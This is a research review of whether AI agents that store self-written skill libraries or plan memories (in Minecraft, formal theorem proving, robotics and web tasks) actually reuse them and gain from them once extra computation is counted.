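Zhu and colleagues ran a larger experiment, on stored plans, with their agent GITM. They gave it ten minutes of game time to obtain a diamond and up to 30 calls to the planning model for each smaller goal. They started with a bare version, added one component at a time, and ran 40 games with each version.

| Version of the agent | Stone pickaxe | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
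|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 with hand-written actions | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| plus splitting the goal into smaller ones | 67.5% | 2.5% | 0% |
| plus feedback after actions | 77.5% | 20% | 5% |
| plus recipes and wiki text | 100% | 57.5% | 35% |
| plus memory | 100% | 95% | 67.5% |

Memory raised the number of games with a diamond from 14 to 27 out of 40, a gain of 32.5 percentage points. A rough 95% confidence interval comes from the usual formula for the difference between two proportions. The standard error is

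√[(0.675 × 0.325 + 0.35 × 0.65) / 40] ≈ 0.106,

and 1.96 times that is about 21 points. The interval therefore runs from about 12 to 53 points. The memory almost certainly helped, but the experiment leaves open whether it helped a little or a great deal. The interval also covers only luck in the games. If all 40 games used the same memory, another round of practice might have produced a better or worse one.

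Memory helped the agent find more diamonds mainly by helping it make an iron pickaxe more often. Without memory, it made an iron pickaxe in 23 games and went on to find a diamond in 14 of them, or 61%. With memory, it made one in 38 games and found a diamond in 27, or 71%. If the share had stayed at 61%, the extra iron pickaxes would still have accounted for about nine of the thirteen additional diamonds. This fits the fact that the steps to an iron pickaxe are much the same in every world, so a plan from an earlier game applies, while the position of the nearest diamond changes each time.

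Outside knowledge had an effect of similar size. Adding recipes and wiki text raised the diamond rate from 5% to 35%, in part because the planner could then look up the depth at which diamonds are common. People wrote that text, so the 30-point gain should be credited to the human-written store rather than to the agent's learning. Zhu and colleagues always added memory last, so their table can't show what memory would do for an agent without the wiki. Memory might help such an agent more, since the agent could learn some of the same facts from experience, or less, if the agent rarely succeeded and had few plans to save.

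The agent with memory had also practised. Zhu and colleagues gave it the materials and tools for one small goal at a time and let it play until it had enough successful plans to merge into one. The agent without memory had no comparable practice. The comparison fairly tests whether practice helps, but it does not separate the effect of storing plans from the effect of the extra play that produced them.

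The time limit may also account for some of the difference. In a separate test of every item, Zhu and colleagues removed the limits on time and model calls, and GITM obtained a diamond in 70% of its games, compared with 67.5% under the limits. The full agent therefore gained little from their removal. Zhu and colleagues did not report the same test for the agent without memory, which might have caught up somewhat.

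### Game agents after Voyager

*JARVIS-1* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2023) describes another Minecraft agent with a memory of successful plans. The agent indexes each plan by the task and what it could see at the time. Experience making a diamond axe can help it make a diamond pickaxe, which takes almost the same materials. GITM carries out its plans with hand-written scripts, while JARVIS-1 uses a controller, a separate component that pursues one short goal at a time and operates the game much as a person would. JARVIS-1 made a diamond pickaxe in up to 12.5% of attempts, and GITM, which had no time limit, made one in 50%. The two tests differ in too many ways for the gap to measure the value of the scripts, but it hints that their value is large.

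A year later, the human-written code included the skill library itself. *Odyssey* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) gave its agent 40 primitives and 183 larger skills, some of which came from Voyager. The harness retrieves the skills whose descriptions best match the current goal, and the model picks one by name rather than writing a program.

Many of the larger skills check their prerequisites. If the agent calls mineDiamond without an iron pickaxe, the program calls craftIronPickaxe, which in turn collects whatever it needs, and so on through 13 nested skills. In 120 runs, the library obtained a diamond within ten minutes 92.5% of the time, and within fifteen minutes every time. A year earlier, obtaining a diamond in ten minutes had been GITM's main test of planning. Odyssey sets the game to peaceful difficulty, so its success rate is not directly comparable with GITM's. Still, once people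 have written a good enough program for this task, a language model has to do almost nothing except choose it.

Liu and colleagues then removed the library and had the model write code from the primitives, as Voyager does. They used an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, far smaller than the leading models of the time, and had trained it further on questions and answers about Minecraft. Losing its library had slowed GPT-4, but this model lost most of its ability to act. Liu and colleagues report that without the library it was "largely incapable of generating executable codes".

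Odyssey also supplies the reverse experiment, in which the library stays the same and the model changes. Liu and colleagues set eight farming tasks, such as shearing a sheep or milking a cow, with five attempts at each. They switched off the automatic handling of prerequisites, so the model had to work out for itself that it needed shears before it could shear anything. The totals across the 40 attempts are:

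- GPT-4o: 36 successes
- the 70-billion-parameter model trained on Minecraft questions: 31
- the 8-billion-parameter model trained on the same questions: 24
- Qwen2-7B: 11
- Baichuan2-7B: 5.

All five models had the same programs available. When the code set the order of steps, the library could obtain diamonds almost by itself, but when the model had to choose the order, success depended heavily on which model it was.

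In more recent work, it is harder to say who wrote a library. For the Minecraft agent in *VistaWise* (2025), people wrote a few template functions and specified each skill's name, inputs and purpose. GPT-4o mini then wrote the code, and fewer than half of the functions needed small corrections by hand. People therefore decided which skills the agent should have, whereas in Voyager the curriculum determined this.

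*Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) tests a library more cleanly, in the dungeon game NetHack and the related MiniHack. Its library, CodeHack, consists of Python skills that can react to new observations while they run. Agents with only primitive commands, only skills, or both use the same software, which treats even a primitive command as a one-step skill. The agents therefore differ in little besides their available actions. By contrast, removing Voyager's library both deletes programs that GPT-4 could call and takes up to five worked examples out of the prompt.

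The main direct evidence of how much a Minecraft agent gains from a code library it built itself is still Voyager's 2023 ablation, which compared three runs with the library to three without it, using a March 2023 version of GPT-4. Odyssey, VistaWise and CodeHack all begin with skills that people wrote or specified, and Smyth and Suglia did not run their agent without its library.

### Stored knowledge or saved work?

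A sceptic could call Voyager's library a cache, a store of results that a computer could work out again. GPT-4 wrote every program in it, in at most four rounds, from its own knowledge and feedback that the game would give again. GPT-4 would need only one more failed round to rediscover even a correction it learned from the game, such as the fact that there is no acacia axe. The 11 successes out of 12 without a library support this view.

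The argument for the library is that reusing saved work can let an agent complete tasks it otherwise couldn't in a limited number of attempts. At the average rates in the new-world test, an agent would complete about eight tasks in 160 rounds with the library and five without it. If the work is also split into stages and the limit applies to each one, an agent that has only four rounds to write a long program from scratch may never finish that stage. That would explain the plateau better than slowness alone, since a slower agent should still find new items, only later.

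Describing the library as a cache fits most of the evidence for GPT-4 on these tasks. The main exception is the plateau reached by the agent without a library. The description fits Odyssey's small model much less well, because that model could not have written its library. Models that write better code than the GPT-4 of 2023 would probably gain less from a stored program for mining cobblestone, though they might still benefit from one that took many attempts to get right. A direct test would be to give the agent without a library more than four rounds per task and more than 160 in total. If it then caught up, the library had been saving work, but if it stayed on its plateau, the stored programs had been letting GPT-4 do things it could not otherwise do.

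## Do agents reuse the programs they store?

Some agents reuse their stored programs often, and others hardly ever do. A library saves work only if the agent uses an old item on a new task, but the Minecraft experiments measured how many tasks an agent completed and how quickly, not how often it called an old skill. Researchers in mathematics counted reuse in LEGO-Prover and TroVE, two systems whose developers had reported higher accuracy from learning a library, and found almost none. Some later systems reuse much more, including two that rewrite solutions into a more general form before storing them.

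### Why higher accuracy does not show reuse

A system that builds a library calls the model many times per problem, both to answer and to write and improve stored items. If the baseline gets far fewer calls, the system can do much better even if its library is useless. For example, if a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, and software can recognise a correct answer, six attempts give it a 1 − 0.9<sup>6</sup>, or about 47%, chance of success.

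Library systems also tend to have the model correct its own errors, split a problem into steps or choose among several answers by vote. Any of these can raise accuracy without a later task reusing a stored function. Writing a helper function may also help on its own, because the model has to work through the general problem first.

Low accuracy doesn't show that a library is bad either. Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024) write in *Library Learning Doesn't* that "an excellent library is useless to a weak reasoner", so they looked for the stored items in the solutions.

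An agent uses a stored item if the item ends up in a solution, either unchanged or adapted. In direct reuse, the solutions to two or more tasks contain the item unchanged or call it by name. In soft reuse, two or more solutions adapt the item. An item that appears in N + 1 solutions counts as reused N times. For example, if an agent writes a function called is_prime for one problem and calls it in two later ones, it has reused the function twice.

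An agent's use of a stored program is by itself weak evidence that keeping a library helps, because the agent may have written the program for the problem it is working on. In that case, it could delete the program afterwards and lose nothing.

### Almost no reuse in LEGO-Prover and TroVE

LEGO-Prover works with Isabelle, a proof assistant that checks every step of a formal proof. The system receives a problem and a proof in ordinary English, and has to turn the proof into one that Isabelle accepts. Its library holds lemmas, which are small proved statements. Lemmas closely resemble code skills, since a larger proof can cite them by name much as one program calls another. Isabelle has also checked each lemma, which is a far stricter test than the one Voyager's critic applies.

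LEGO-Prover has two parts that run at the same time. The prover proposes lemmas that might help, retrieves some from the library and writes the proof. The evolver tries to prove the proposed lemmas and rewrites old ones to make them more useful.

TroVE writes Python programs to solve mathematical word problems. A model attempts each problem 15 times. In five attempts it doesn't use the library, in five it writes a new helper function for the library, and in five it tries to use an existing function. The system then takes the most common answer.

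Berlot-Attwell and colleagues analysed logs released by LEGO-Prover's developers. The logs cover the final attempts on 495 solved problems from miniF2F, a set of formal mathematics problems, with a problem counted twice if the system solved it under two sets of conditions. LEGO-Prover had learned more than 20,000 lemmas, of which 1,233, or about 6%, appeared in the prompts for these attempts. Only one lemma appeared word for word in two solutions, and none appeared in three. Someone who read the whole library to learn how LEGO-Prover proves theorems would therefore spend most of their time on lemmas that were not in the prompts for these successful attempts.

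A looser search, for lemma names, found six that appeared in two solutions. But a solution can keep a lemma's name and change its content. In one case, the prompt contained a lemma called algebra_1_generalized, which states that *a*² + 2*ab* + *b*² = (*a* + *b*)². The solution contained a lemma with the same name about the product (*a* − *b*)(*a* + *c*).

TroVE's developers had not released logs, so Berlot-Attwell and colleagues ran the system again on MATH, a set of competition problems, and came within two percentage points of the reported accuracy. The final libraries contained 15 functions, covering three of the seven subjects. Across 3,201 questions, correct solutions reused these functions only three times: is_prime twice and a test for perfect squares once. The count leaves out stored lines such as "import math", which the model could easily have written without a library.

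### Results with reuse blocked

The LEGO-Prover logs don't show whether the evolver reused lemmas to build other lemmas, or whether the prover learned from a lemma without copying it. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues therefore ran ablations that blocked reuse of any kind.

Researchers compared LEGO-Prover with a version that gave each problem its own database, so that nothing could pass between problems. They ran both versions on 12 randomly chosen problems, with up to 50 attempts at each, and did the experiment twice. The version without sharing solved one problem fewer. In the proofs that only the full version found, the library could have supplied at most some very simple facts, such as *a*² ≥ 0.

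This is weak evidence by itself. One problem in 12 is about eight percentage points, which would be a respectable gain if it held up on a larger set. A set of 12 also offers few chances to reuse a lemma from one problem in another, as Berlot-Attwell and colleagues acknowledge.

The TroVE ablation is stronger evidence. It replaced the attempts that import from the library with more of the other two kinds, keeping the total at 15. Accuracy rose from 25.8% to 29.0% in number theory, and also rose in counting and intermediate algebra. Two of the three increases were statistically significant. The full system did slightly better only in geometry, where the library contained nothing but import statements. Accuracy probably rose in the other subjects because the full system had used a third of its attempts trying to reuse functions from a library that contained little of use.

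TroVE's developers reported a score of 20% on MATH for their system and 12% for a baseline that writes programs directly. *A Compute-Matched Re-Evaluation of TroVE on MATH* (Sesterhenn, Berlot-Attwell et al., 2025) traced most of that gap to TroVE making more model calls per problem. The baseline's reported score was close to what the re-evaluation found with one call per problem. With 15 calls, the same number as TroVE, the baseline scored 24%, while TroVE scored 22% when rerun.

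Sesterhenn and colleagues also found a mistake that had lowered TroVE's score. Its code picked one answer from each of the three kinds of attempt and then chose among those, instead of taking a vote among all 15 answers. Fixing this raised TroVE to 25%, which is not significantly better than the baseline. They tested only one model, the 7-billion-parameter CodeLlama used in the original work, and their results for other kinds of problem are preliminary.

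### A score for soft reuse

LEGO-Prover's developers had anticipated part of the criticism, writing that many of its skills could not be reused directly but were helpful as reference examples. To test this claim in *LLM Library Learning Fails*, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025) needed to measure how much of a lemma is carried over into a solution.

Their score adapts edit distance, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into another. They count words and symbols separated by spaces, and make insertions free because a proof should contain more than the lemma. They then divide the distance by the lemma's length. By this definition 0 means full use, but their worked examples run the other way, with values near 1 for close copies. The version that matches the examples is

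score = 1 − (deletions + replacements) / (words in the lemma).

Since insertions cost nothing, this equals the largest share of the lemma's words that appear in the solution in the same order.

Here is an invented lemma of ten words, in simplified notation: `lemma square_pos : x * x >= 0 by simp`. The word "simp" is an instruction to Isabelle to finish the proof by simplification. We assume that each line below is a complete solution.

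| Solution | Lemma words kept in order | Score |
|---|---|---|
| `lemma step1 : x * x >= 0 by simp` | 9 of 10 | 0.9 |
| `have step1 : y * y >= 0 by simp` | 6 of 10 | 0.6 |
| `have step1 : z + 1 = 1 + z by simp` | 3 of 10 | 0.3 |

The second solution contains the same mathematics as the lemma but scores only 0.6 because it uses a different letter. The third is unrelated to the lemma but scores 0.3 because both contain a colon and the words "by simp". A score therefore means little without a baseline.

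Berlot-Attwell and colleagues compared the retrieved lemmas with two other groups. The first was lemmas that LEGO-Prover had written but not retrieved for the problem, which resemble the retrieved ones in style and subject. The second was unrelated lemmas written by people. If the prover uses the retrieved lemmas in its prompt, high scores should be more common for them than for either comparison group.

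### Use without reuse

The 2025 study ran LEGO-Prover with GPT-4o-mini on all of the miniF2F test problems, and with the more expensive GPT-4o and o3-mini on random samples of them. The prover used its lemmas. With GPT-4o-mini, 13 of 189 successful proofs contained a retrieved lemma word for word, and 47 contained a lemma's name. Retrieved lemmas also had high soft-use scores more often than the comparison groups did.

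In 273 successful proofs across the three models, no lemma appeared word for word in more than one. One lemma's name did appear in two proofs, but in a faulty step that human-written correction software then replaced. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues also counted the lemmas that reached a given soft-use score in at least two solutions, and retrieved lemmas did no better than lemmas the prover had never seen.

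One of their examples suggests why. The problem was to simplify the product (2 + 3)(2² + 3²)(2⁴ + 3⁴)⋯(2⁶⁴ + 3⁶⁴). The prover copied a retrieved lemma almost exactly, for a score of 0.96. The lemma works for any number of factors, but only when the two numbers are 2 and 3, so few other problems could need it. A lemma for any two numbers *a* and *b* would have been almost as easy to prove and more likely to be reused.

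At first sight, LEGO-Prover still seemed to help GPT-4o and o3-mini. When both systems had the same number of attempts, it solved more problems with these two models than Draft-Sketch-Prove did, a simple baseline that asks the model to turn the English proof directly into an Isabelle proof.

But an attempt by LEGO-Prover costs more than one by the baseline, because its prover works in two stages while the evolver runs alongside it. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues used the price of the model calls to measure computation, and estimated that each attempt costs about 6 times as much as the baseline's with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, and 14 times as much with o3-mini. The table shows the percentage of problems each system solved before and after they were given equal budgets.

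| Model and share of test problems | Simple baseline | LEGO-Prover, equal attempts | LEGO-Prover, matched budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, all | 35.9% | 25.8% | 17.5% |
| GPT-4o, 20% | 23.1% | 29.3% | 23.8% |
| GPT-4o, 10% | 25.0% | 29.2% | 22.2% |
| GPT-4o, 5% | 25.0% | 33.3% | 22.2% |
| o3-mini, 10% | 19.4% | 27.8% | 15.3% |
| o3-mini, 5% | 19.4% | 36.1% | 19.4% |

LEGO-Prover's advantage disappears in every row where it had one. It is clearly worse with GPT-4o-mini on the full set, but the smallest samples contain only about a dozen problems, too few to conclude from the last column that it is also worse with the stronger models.

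The matched budget left LEGO-Prover with only 3 to 17 attempts per problem, which may have been too few to build a good library. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues therefore also gave LEGO-Prover its full run and increased the baseline's attempts instead. With GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, the baseline matched or beat LEGO-Prover throughout. They could not afford to repeat this test with o3-mini, so the small number of attempts may still have put LEGO-Prover at a disadvantage with that model.

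The rerun may also have underperformed for some unknown reason. LEGO-Prover's developers had reported solving 50% of the test problems with the older GPT-3.5, about twice the share solved with GPT-4o-mini in the rerun. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues tried rewording the prompts and could not explain the gap. But the finding of one reuse among 1,233 lemmas comes from the developers' own logs, not from the rerun.

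DynaSaur, an agent that writes its own actions as Python functions and keeps them for later, shows a similar combination of high scores and little reuse outside mathematics. Its developers reported leading results in 2024 on GAIA, a test for general-purpose assistants, but found that the agent seldom reused its functions directly. They suggested that a better order of tasks might help. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suspect that extra computation explains the scores, because the comparison allowed every agent 20 steps and a step can take more computation in one system than in another. They did not test this by running DynaSaur with the same amount of computation as the other agents.

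### Systems that reuse more

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) designed *DreamProver* to avoid LEGO-Prover's problem. Si, who co-wrote both sceptical studies, also co-wrote *DreamProver*. The system works with Lean, another proof assistant, and builds a separate library for each area of mathematics from a set of training problems. It alternates between proving theorems and reorganising the lemmas it has learned. To reorganise them, it groups similar lemmas, has a model write more general ones for each group, and deletes lemmas that earlier proofs seldom used. The library stays below 100 lemmas, so all of it fits in the prompt.

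Zhang, Sun and colleagues then counted how often the finished libraries appeared in proofs of new theorems.

| Area | Lemmas in library | Lemmas used | Total uses | Proofs that used a lemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inequalities | 41 | 35 | 93 | 71 of 104 |
| Number theory | 75 | 29 | 37 | 29 of 37 |
| Combinatorics | 39 | 19 | 23 | 18 of 26 |

Overall, 71% of the proofs used at least one stored lemma. By the stricter definition of direct reuse, the result is strong mainly for inequalities. In number theory, 29 lemmas account for 37 uses, so at least 21 of them were used only once in the test proofs. But even a single use is stronger evidence of reuse here than in LEGO-Prover, because DreamProver had learned the lemma from different problems.

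On the inequality problems, DreamProver solved 104 of 154 with its library and 55 without one. Hilbert, an earlier system that breaks theorems into smaller ones, solved 89. DreamProver produced 42% fewer output tokens (the units of text that a model writes) than Hilbert, so more computation on the test problems can't explain its lead. However, the token count excludes the computation used to build the library.

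*VeriBase* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to software. Agents write programs in Lean and prove that the programs meet their specifications, and the system turns finished solutions into a library of functions and theorems about them. For example, it might start with a function that sorts whole numbers by their last digit, extract the step that inserts one number into a sorted list, and rewrite that step to work for any type of item and any sorting rule. Lean then checks that the general version can still do the original job.

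The agents solved 63.0% of test problems on average without a library, 73.0% with a general library, and 78.5% when a second library specific to the benchmark was added. Every version had 30 minutes per problem. Of the 661 successful solutions with both libraries, 117 referred by name to stored code and 173 to stored theorems. These groups overlap, so between 26% and 31% of the solutions named something from the libraries. The true share is probably higher, because the count misses some shorter forms of reference.

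That is hardly more than the 25% of proofs that contained the name of a retrieved lemma when LEGO-Prover ran with GPT-4o-mini. But LEGO-Prover could write a lemma for a problem and then use it on the same problem, while Zhang, Li and colleagues froze their libraries before the test, so every library item in a solution came from earlier tasks. In one case, an agent solved a problem about overlapping intervals using a function for finding the largest number in a list, which came from a problem about chairs in a waiting room, and two theorems about that function. It took 213 seconds, whereas the same model ran out of time without the libraries.

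The clearest counts of repeated use come from robotics. *SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that write control programs for robots and save useful parts as code skills. During the first half of a set of 105 simulated tasks, three runs with Anthropic's Opus 5 imported 202 different stored skills a total of 660 times. The agent wrote one skill to pick up a bowl by its rim because the bowl was wider than the robot's gripper, and 66 later programs used that skill.

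The agents' final programs imported only 16% to 21% of the skill files in a library, and the most popular tenth of the skills accounted for 40% to 68% of all uses. Someone checking such a library could cover much of its effect on the robot by checking those skills first.

Frequent reuse can also hurt performance. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol imported library code in more than half of its programs, but its success rate on the 105 tasks fell from 46.9% without a library to 42.4% with its own. In the failures that Wang, Li and colleagues inspected, the model had carried over numerical settings from earlier tasks and kept adjusting them after they failed in the new scene. With the library Opus 5 had written, GPT-5.6-sol reached 60.6%.

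*LAGO* (2026) reports the highest reuse rate. Its system gives parts of a task to sub-agents and stores their specifications, called options, in a library. Between 78.8% and 86.4% of the options it used came from the library, and it created the rest. In one run of 150 tasks, it reused an option 276 times and created a new one 51 times. But this rate measures retrieval, and *LAGO* warns that it does not measure the "causal value of retrieved content". By a similar measure, LEGO-Prover would also appear to reuse its library often, since it put hundreds of stored lemmas into its prompts.

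### Other explanations for the low reuse

The problems given to LEGO-Prover and TroVE may have had too little in common. After reading through the MATH problems, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suspected that they were too varied and that Python's standard libraries already covered what the problems had in common. The is_prime function fits this explanation, since a widely used Python mathematics library includes the same test. They propose building a set of problems around a known library, so that researchers could compare what a system learns with what it could have learned.

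DreamProver's results show that competition problems can share useful lemmas, at least within one area. Zhang, Sun and colleagues also tried a simpler method, similar to LEGO-Prover's, on the same inequality problems. It stores lemmas after a single pass and retrieves them by similarity. It solved 61 problems, compared with 55 for no library and 104 for DreamProver, so it missed most of what the problems had in common. Nobody in these studies ran DreamProver on miniF2F or MATH, so the explanation could still hold for those two sets.

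The models may also have been too weak. TroVE's model was small even for its time, and the LEGO-Prover logs come from GPT-3.5. The 2025 study is partial evidence against this explanation, because GPT-4o and o3-mini were much better at mathematics and still did not reuse lemmas. But all of these models are well behind those of 2026. With the same software and tasks, the *SEAR* agents reused between 26 and 202 skills, depending on the model. One small model, Inkling-small, wrote so few working programs that its three libraries held 0, 2 and 6 skills after 47 tasks.

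Model strength can't be the whole explanation, because the simpler method that solved 61 inequality problems used GPT-5.3-Codex, a 2026 model. A stronger model probably makes reuse more likely, but the library also has to contain items general enough to use on a second problem.

The hardest explanation to rule out is that a stored example helps without being copied. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues concede that their score would miss a proof that imitates a lemma's overall structure in different words. Their ablations don't depend on the score, because removing the library removes any help it gives. Removing TroVE's library barely reduced its performance. The 12-problem test of LEGO-Prover does not rule out a moderate benefit, though the matched-budget results suggest that any benefit was too small to justify the resources the library used.

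*VeriBase* tests this more directly. On 100 programming problems, an agent with no library solved 69%, one that could search complete past solutions solved 72%, and one with the generalised library solved 85%. The three-problem difference between the first two could easily be luck. Old solutions may have helped a little as examples, but the agent gained much more from general functions and theorems that it could call.

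Two other systems do seem to benefit from examples or notes that they don't copy. In *SEAR*, the model DeepSeek-v4-flash gained 18 points on one set of tasks from a library of skills and written notes, although only about a third of its programs there imported any library code. The programs that copied the most from the notes succeeded 75% of the time, compared with 87% for those that copied nothing. The agent in *Ghost in the Minecraft* found more diamonds with its memory, even though its stored plans served only as references. It had an easier job than LEGO-Prover, because it looked up a plan for the same small goal it had reached before, and only the landscape had changed.

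## Do self-written libraries help once their cost is counted?

Self-written libraries mostly don't help web agents once the computation they use is counted. Agents that write their own skills have beaten plain agents in several tests, but writing the skills, checking them and keeping them in context takes computation that a plain agent can use for more steps towards finishing the task. When researchers compared the two on roughly equal budgets in 2026, the plain agent did better. Similarly, a simple baseline had earlier caught up with LEGO-Prover in mathematics. A library is more likely to be worth the computation when tasks are long and repetitive, or when many later tasks reuse it.

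### How a browsing session becomes a program

Most of the evidence comes from WebArena, a set of 812 tasks on working copies of five kinds of website: an online shop, the shop's administration pages, a discussion forum, a site for software projects and a map. The agent receives each page as a text outline in which every button and box has a number. It clicks, types and scrolls until it gives an answer or runs out of steps, and a program then checks the result.

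Wang, Gandhi and colleagues (2025), in *Inducing Programmatic Skills for Agentic Tasks*, presented Agent Skill Induction (ASI), which writes code skills between tasks. (They are not the Wang and colleagues who built Voyager.) The agent first attempts a task with ordinary clicks. A language model judges whether it succeeded, because the agent never sees WebArena's own verdict. If the judge approves, the software removes any steps that caused errors, and a model writes one or more Python functions that bundle the useful actions. It then rewrites the session to call them. In one session, the agent searched the shop's reviews for the word "satisfied":

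```
original session                  rewritten session
click "Marketing"                 open_marketing_reviews()
click "All Reviews"
type "satisfied" in search box    search_reviews("satisfied")
click "Search"
send the answer: 2                (removed)
```

The software cuts everything in the rewritten session after the last call to a skill, because otherwise the remaining steps would submit the right answer even if the functions worked badly. The agent then runs the session on the website and has to finish the task from wherever the functions leave it. ASI stores the functions if the judge considers the task solved, the session called at least one new function, and every call changed the page. The agent can then call each stored function as a single action. Like Voyager's check, the test covers only the task that produced the function.

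Agent Workflow Memory (AWM), the earlier system from the same group, extracts text routines from approved sessions and adds them, untested, to the prompt for later tasks on the same site. With the same model, AWM added new routines 31.4% of the time, whereas ASI's programs passed their test only 15.6% of the time.

### The original gains

With GPT-4, AWM solved 35.5% of WebArena's tasks. The best earlier agent that used no human-written knowledge of the sites solved 23.5%, and a version of it that saw only the text outline, as AWM did, solved 15.0%. Many WebArena tasks share a template, so a routine from one can fit another almost exactly. To check whether this explained AWM's lead, Wang and colleagues also tested it on a subset with one task from each template. AWM solved 33.2% of those tasks, compared with 20.5% for the text-only version of the earlier agent.

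For the ASI study, Wang and colleagues switched to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The plain agent solved 32.7% of the tasks, AWM 36.3% and ASI 40.4%. The abstract reports that ASI beat the plain agent by 23.5% and AWM by 11.3%, but these are relative gains. The differences were 7.7 and 4.1 percentage points, and 4.1 points is about 33 tasks. AWM's lead over the plain agent was only 3.6 points with this model, which already did better without AWM than the earlier one.

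Unlike AWM, ASI writes its skills as programs and tests them. An ablation on the shop's tasks separates the effects of these two differences.

| What the agent received | Success |
|---|---|
| Untested text, in the prompt | 32.6% |
| Tested programs, in the prompt but not callable | 36.4% |
| Tested programs rewritten as text, in the prompt | 39.0% |
| Tested programs as callable actions | 40.1% |

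Testing the skills seems to have mattered more than whether they were stored as text or programs. Tested text beat untested text by 6.4 points, though the gap may be somewhat smaller, since AWM, which stores untested text, scored 34.8% on the same site in the main results. Callable programs added 1.1 points, or about two of the shop's 187 tasks. The programs did worst when the agent could read them but not call them, partly because it kept trying to call them anyway.

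AWM's experiments suggest the same conclusion. On Mind2Web, a test that uses recorded web pages, routines written as text and as code led to almost the same share of correct steps (45.4% and 45.1%). When Wang and colleagues let the agent call routines as actions, it did so in only 18.5% of tasks. Some calls also failed because a fixed program can't adapt when a website responds unexpectedly. For example, a routine for booking a flight types "New York" and continues to its next step, but the website may respond with a list of nearby airports that the routine has no step to handle.

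Code still had an advantage that the small last gap in the table does not reflect. ASI could test the skills only because they were first written as programs, even when it later turned them into text.

The gains were larger on longer tasks. Wang and colleagues wrote some tasks with several parts, such as changing both the billing and the shipping address after a move. On the address task, the plain agent used up its 50 steps without finishing, while AWM finished in 27 steps and ASI in four. Across all these tasks, ASI reached 80% of the intermediate goals on average, AWM 59% and the plain agent 41%. They chose the tasks because they expected programs to do well on them, so the results are evidence about repetitive work, not web tasks in general.

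### The library's effect and the best use of a budget

*What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (Zhang, 2026), a review of how researchers test tools and skills, separates questions that studies often treat as one. One question is whether switching on a library will improve an agent that someone already runs. They can find out by running the agent on the same tasks with and without the library. The comparison doesn't need to correct for any extra computation, because that is part of what they are switching on. The original ASI and AWM results answer this question.

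Someone with a fixed budget needs to know whether a library is the best way to spend it. Finding out requires capping total spending and comparing the agent that has a library with one that uses the same budget sensibly without it. A library can improve an agent, but less than extra steps would for the same budget. As Zhang points out, that wouldn't refute the finding that the library helps.

The original papers provide little evidence on whether self-written libraries still help once the work of building them is counted. ASI's solutions averaged 5.0 steps and the plain agent's averaged 5.6, but one ASI step can contain several clicks, and the count excludes the work of writing and testing the skills.

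### A plain agent with five more steps

Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues (2026), in *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?*, tested AWM, ASI and ReasoningBank, which stores short written lessons from successes and failures. Each system could take up to 10 steps per task. The plain agent had no library but could take 15 steps, and a simple rule deleted text that appeared twice in the page outline it saw.

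The researchers tested three models on 655 tasks from four of the WebArena sites, leaving out the map because it was unreliable. They ran every combination three times. They counted all the tokens each system used, including those for judging sessions and writing skills. The table shows the share of tasks solved, with thousands of tokens per task in brackets.

| Model | Plain agent | AWM | ASI | ReasoningBank |
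|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 44.8% (73.6) | 39.3% (99.3) | 41.0% (107.3) | 39.3% (82.6) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 32.7% (90.2) | 27.0% (88.5) | 29.0% (99.8) | 24.6% (81.0) |
| Qwen 3.6-27B | 42.1% (95.5) | 38.0% (115.0) | 40.2% (125.8) | 37.0% (101.9) |

The plain agent solved the most tasks with every model, leading ASI by 3.8, 3.7 and 2.0 points. These differences have standard errors of roughly 0.6 to 0.9 points, judging by the spread between runs, so luck is unlikely to explain them, except perhaps with Qwen. Among the three systems that store something, ASI did best with every model, which supports the earlier finding that tested programs work better than untested text. ASI also used the most tokens.

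The budgets matched only approximately, because an agent decides when to stop working on a task. Hajimiri and colleagues could limit its steps but not set its exact spending. In most cases the plain agent spent less, which favoured the libraries. But with GPT-5.4-mini, the plain agent spent slightly more than AWM and about 11% more than ReasoningBank.

The plain agent also had two advantages at once, more steps and shorter pages. Hajimiri and colleagues separated them using Gemini 3 Flash. Averaging their results over the four sites, weighted by the number of tasks, gives:

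| Agent (Gemini 3 Flash) | Success | Thousands of tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, 10 steps | 41.4% | 72.7 |
| Plain, 10 steps, pruned pages | 42.6% | 63.9 |
| Plain, 15 steps | 45.4% | 82.7 |
| Plain, 15 steps, pruned pages | 44.8% | 73.6 |
| ASI, 10 steps | 41.0% | 107.3 |

The extra steps account for most of the higher success rate, and pruning saves roughly as many tokens as they use. The strongest evidence against ASI is in the first row, where a plain agent with the same 10 steps and no pruning solved as many tasks with about a third fewer tokens. So with this model, the library didn't improve the overall success rate, even before counting tokens. Results varied by site, with ASI scoring 4.0 points higher than this agent on the shop's administration pages and 4.3 points lower on the software site.

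Hajimiri and colleagues then raised the step limits to 20 for the plain agent and 15 for the others, using Qwen on three of the sites. The plain agent solved 48.6% of the tasks with 106,200 tokens per task, and ASI solved 47.4% with 145,600. The 1.2-point difference is about the size of its standard error, so the two tied on success, but ASI used 37% more tokens.

On WorkArena, a test of office tasks in business software, the plain agent and ReasoningBank both solved 55.6% of tasks with Qwen, while AWM solved 53.5% and ASI 48.5%. Text memory looks more competitive on this test, but ASI's code library does not.

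None of these models was among the strongest available by the end of 2026. Hajimiri and colleagues suspect that recent models can already do much of the planning and navigation that libraries once supplied. AWM's shrinking lead fits that explanation, although that trend comes from comparing different experiments.

### Why the stored skills helped so little

ASI's test passed many functions that didn't work. On the shop's tasks with GPT-5.4-mini, the new function failed almost immediately in 72% of the tests. In more than half of those cases, the agent recovered and finished the task with ordinary clicks, and the judge accepted the result, so ASI stored the function. ASI also requires every call to change the page, but a function can meet that requirement with one successful click and fail on the next.

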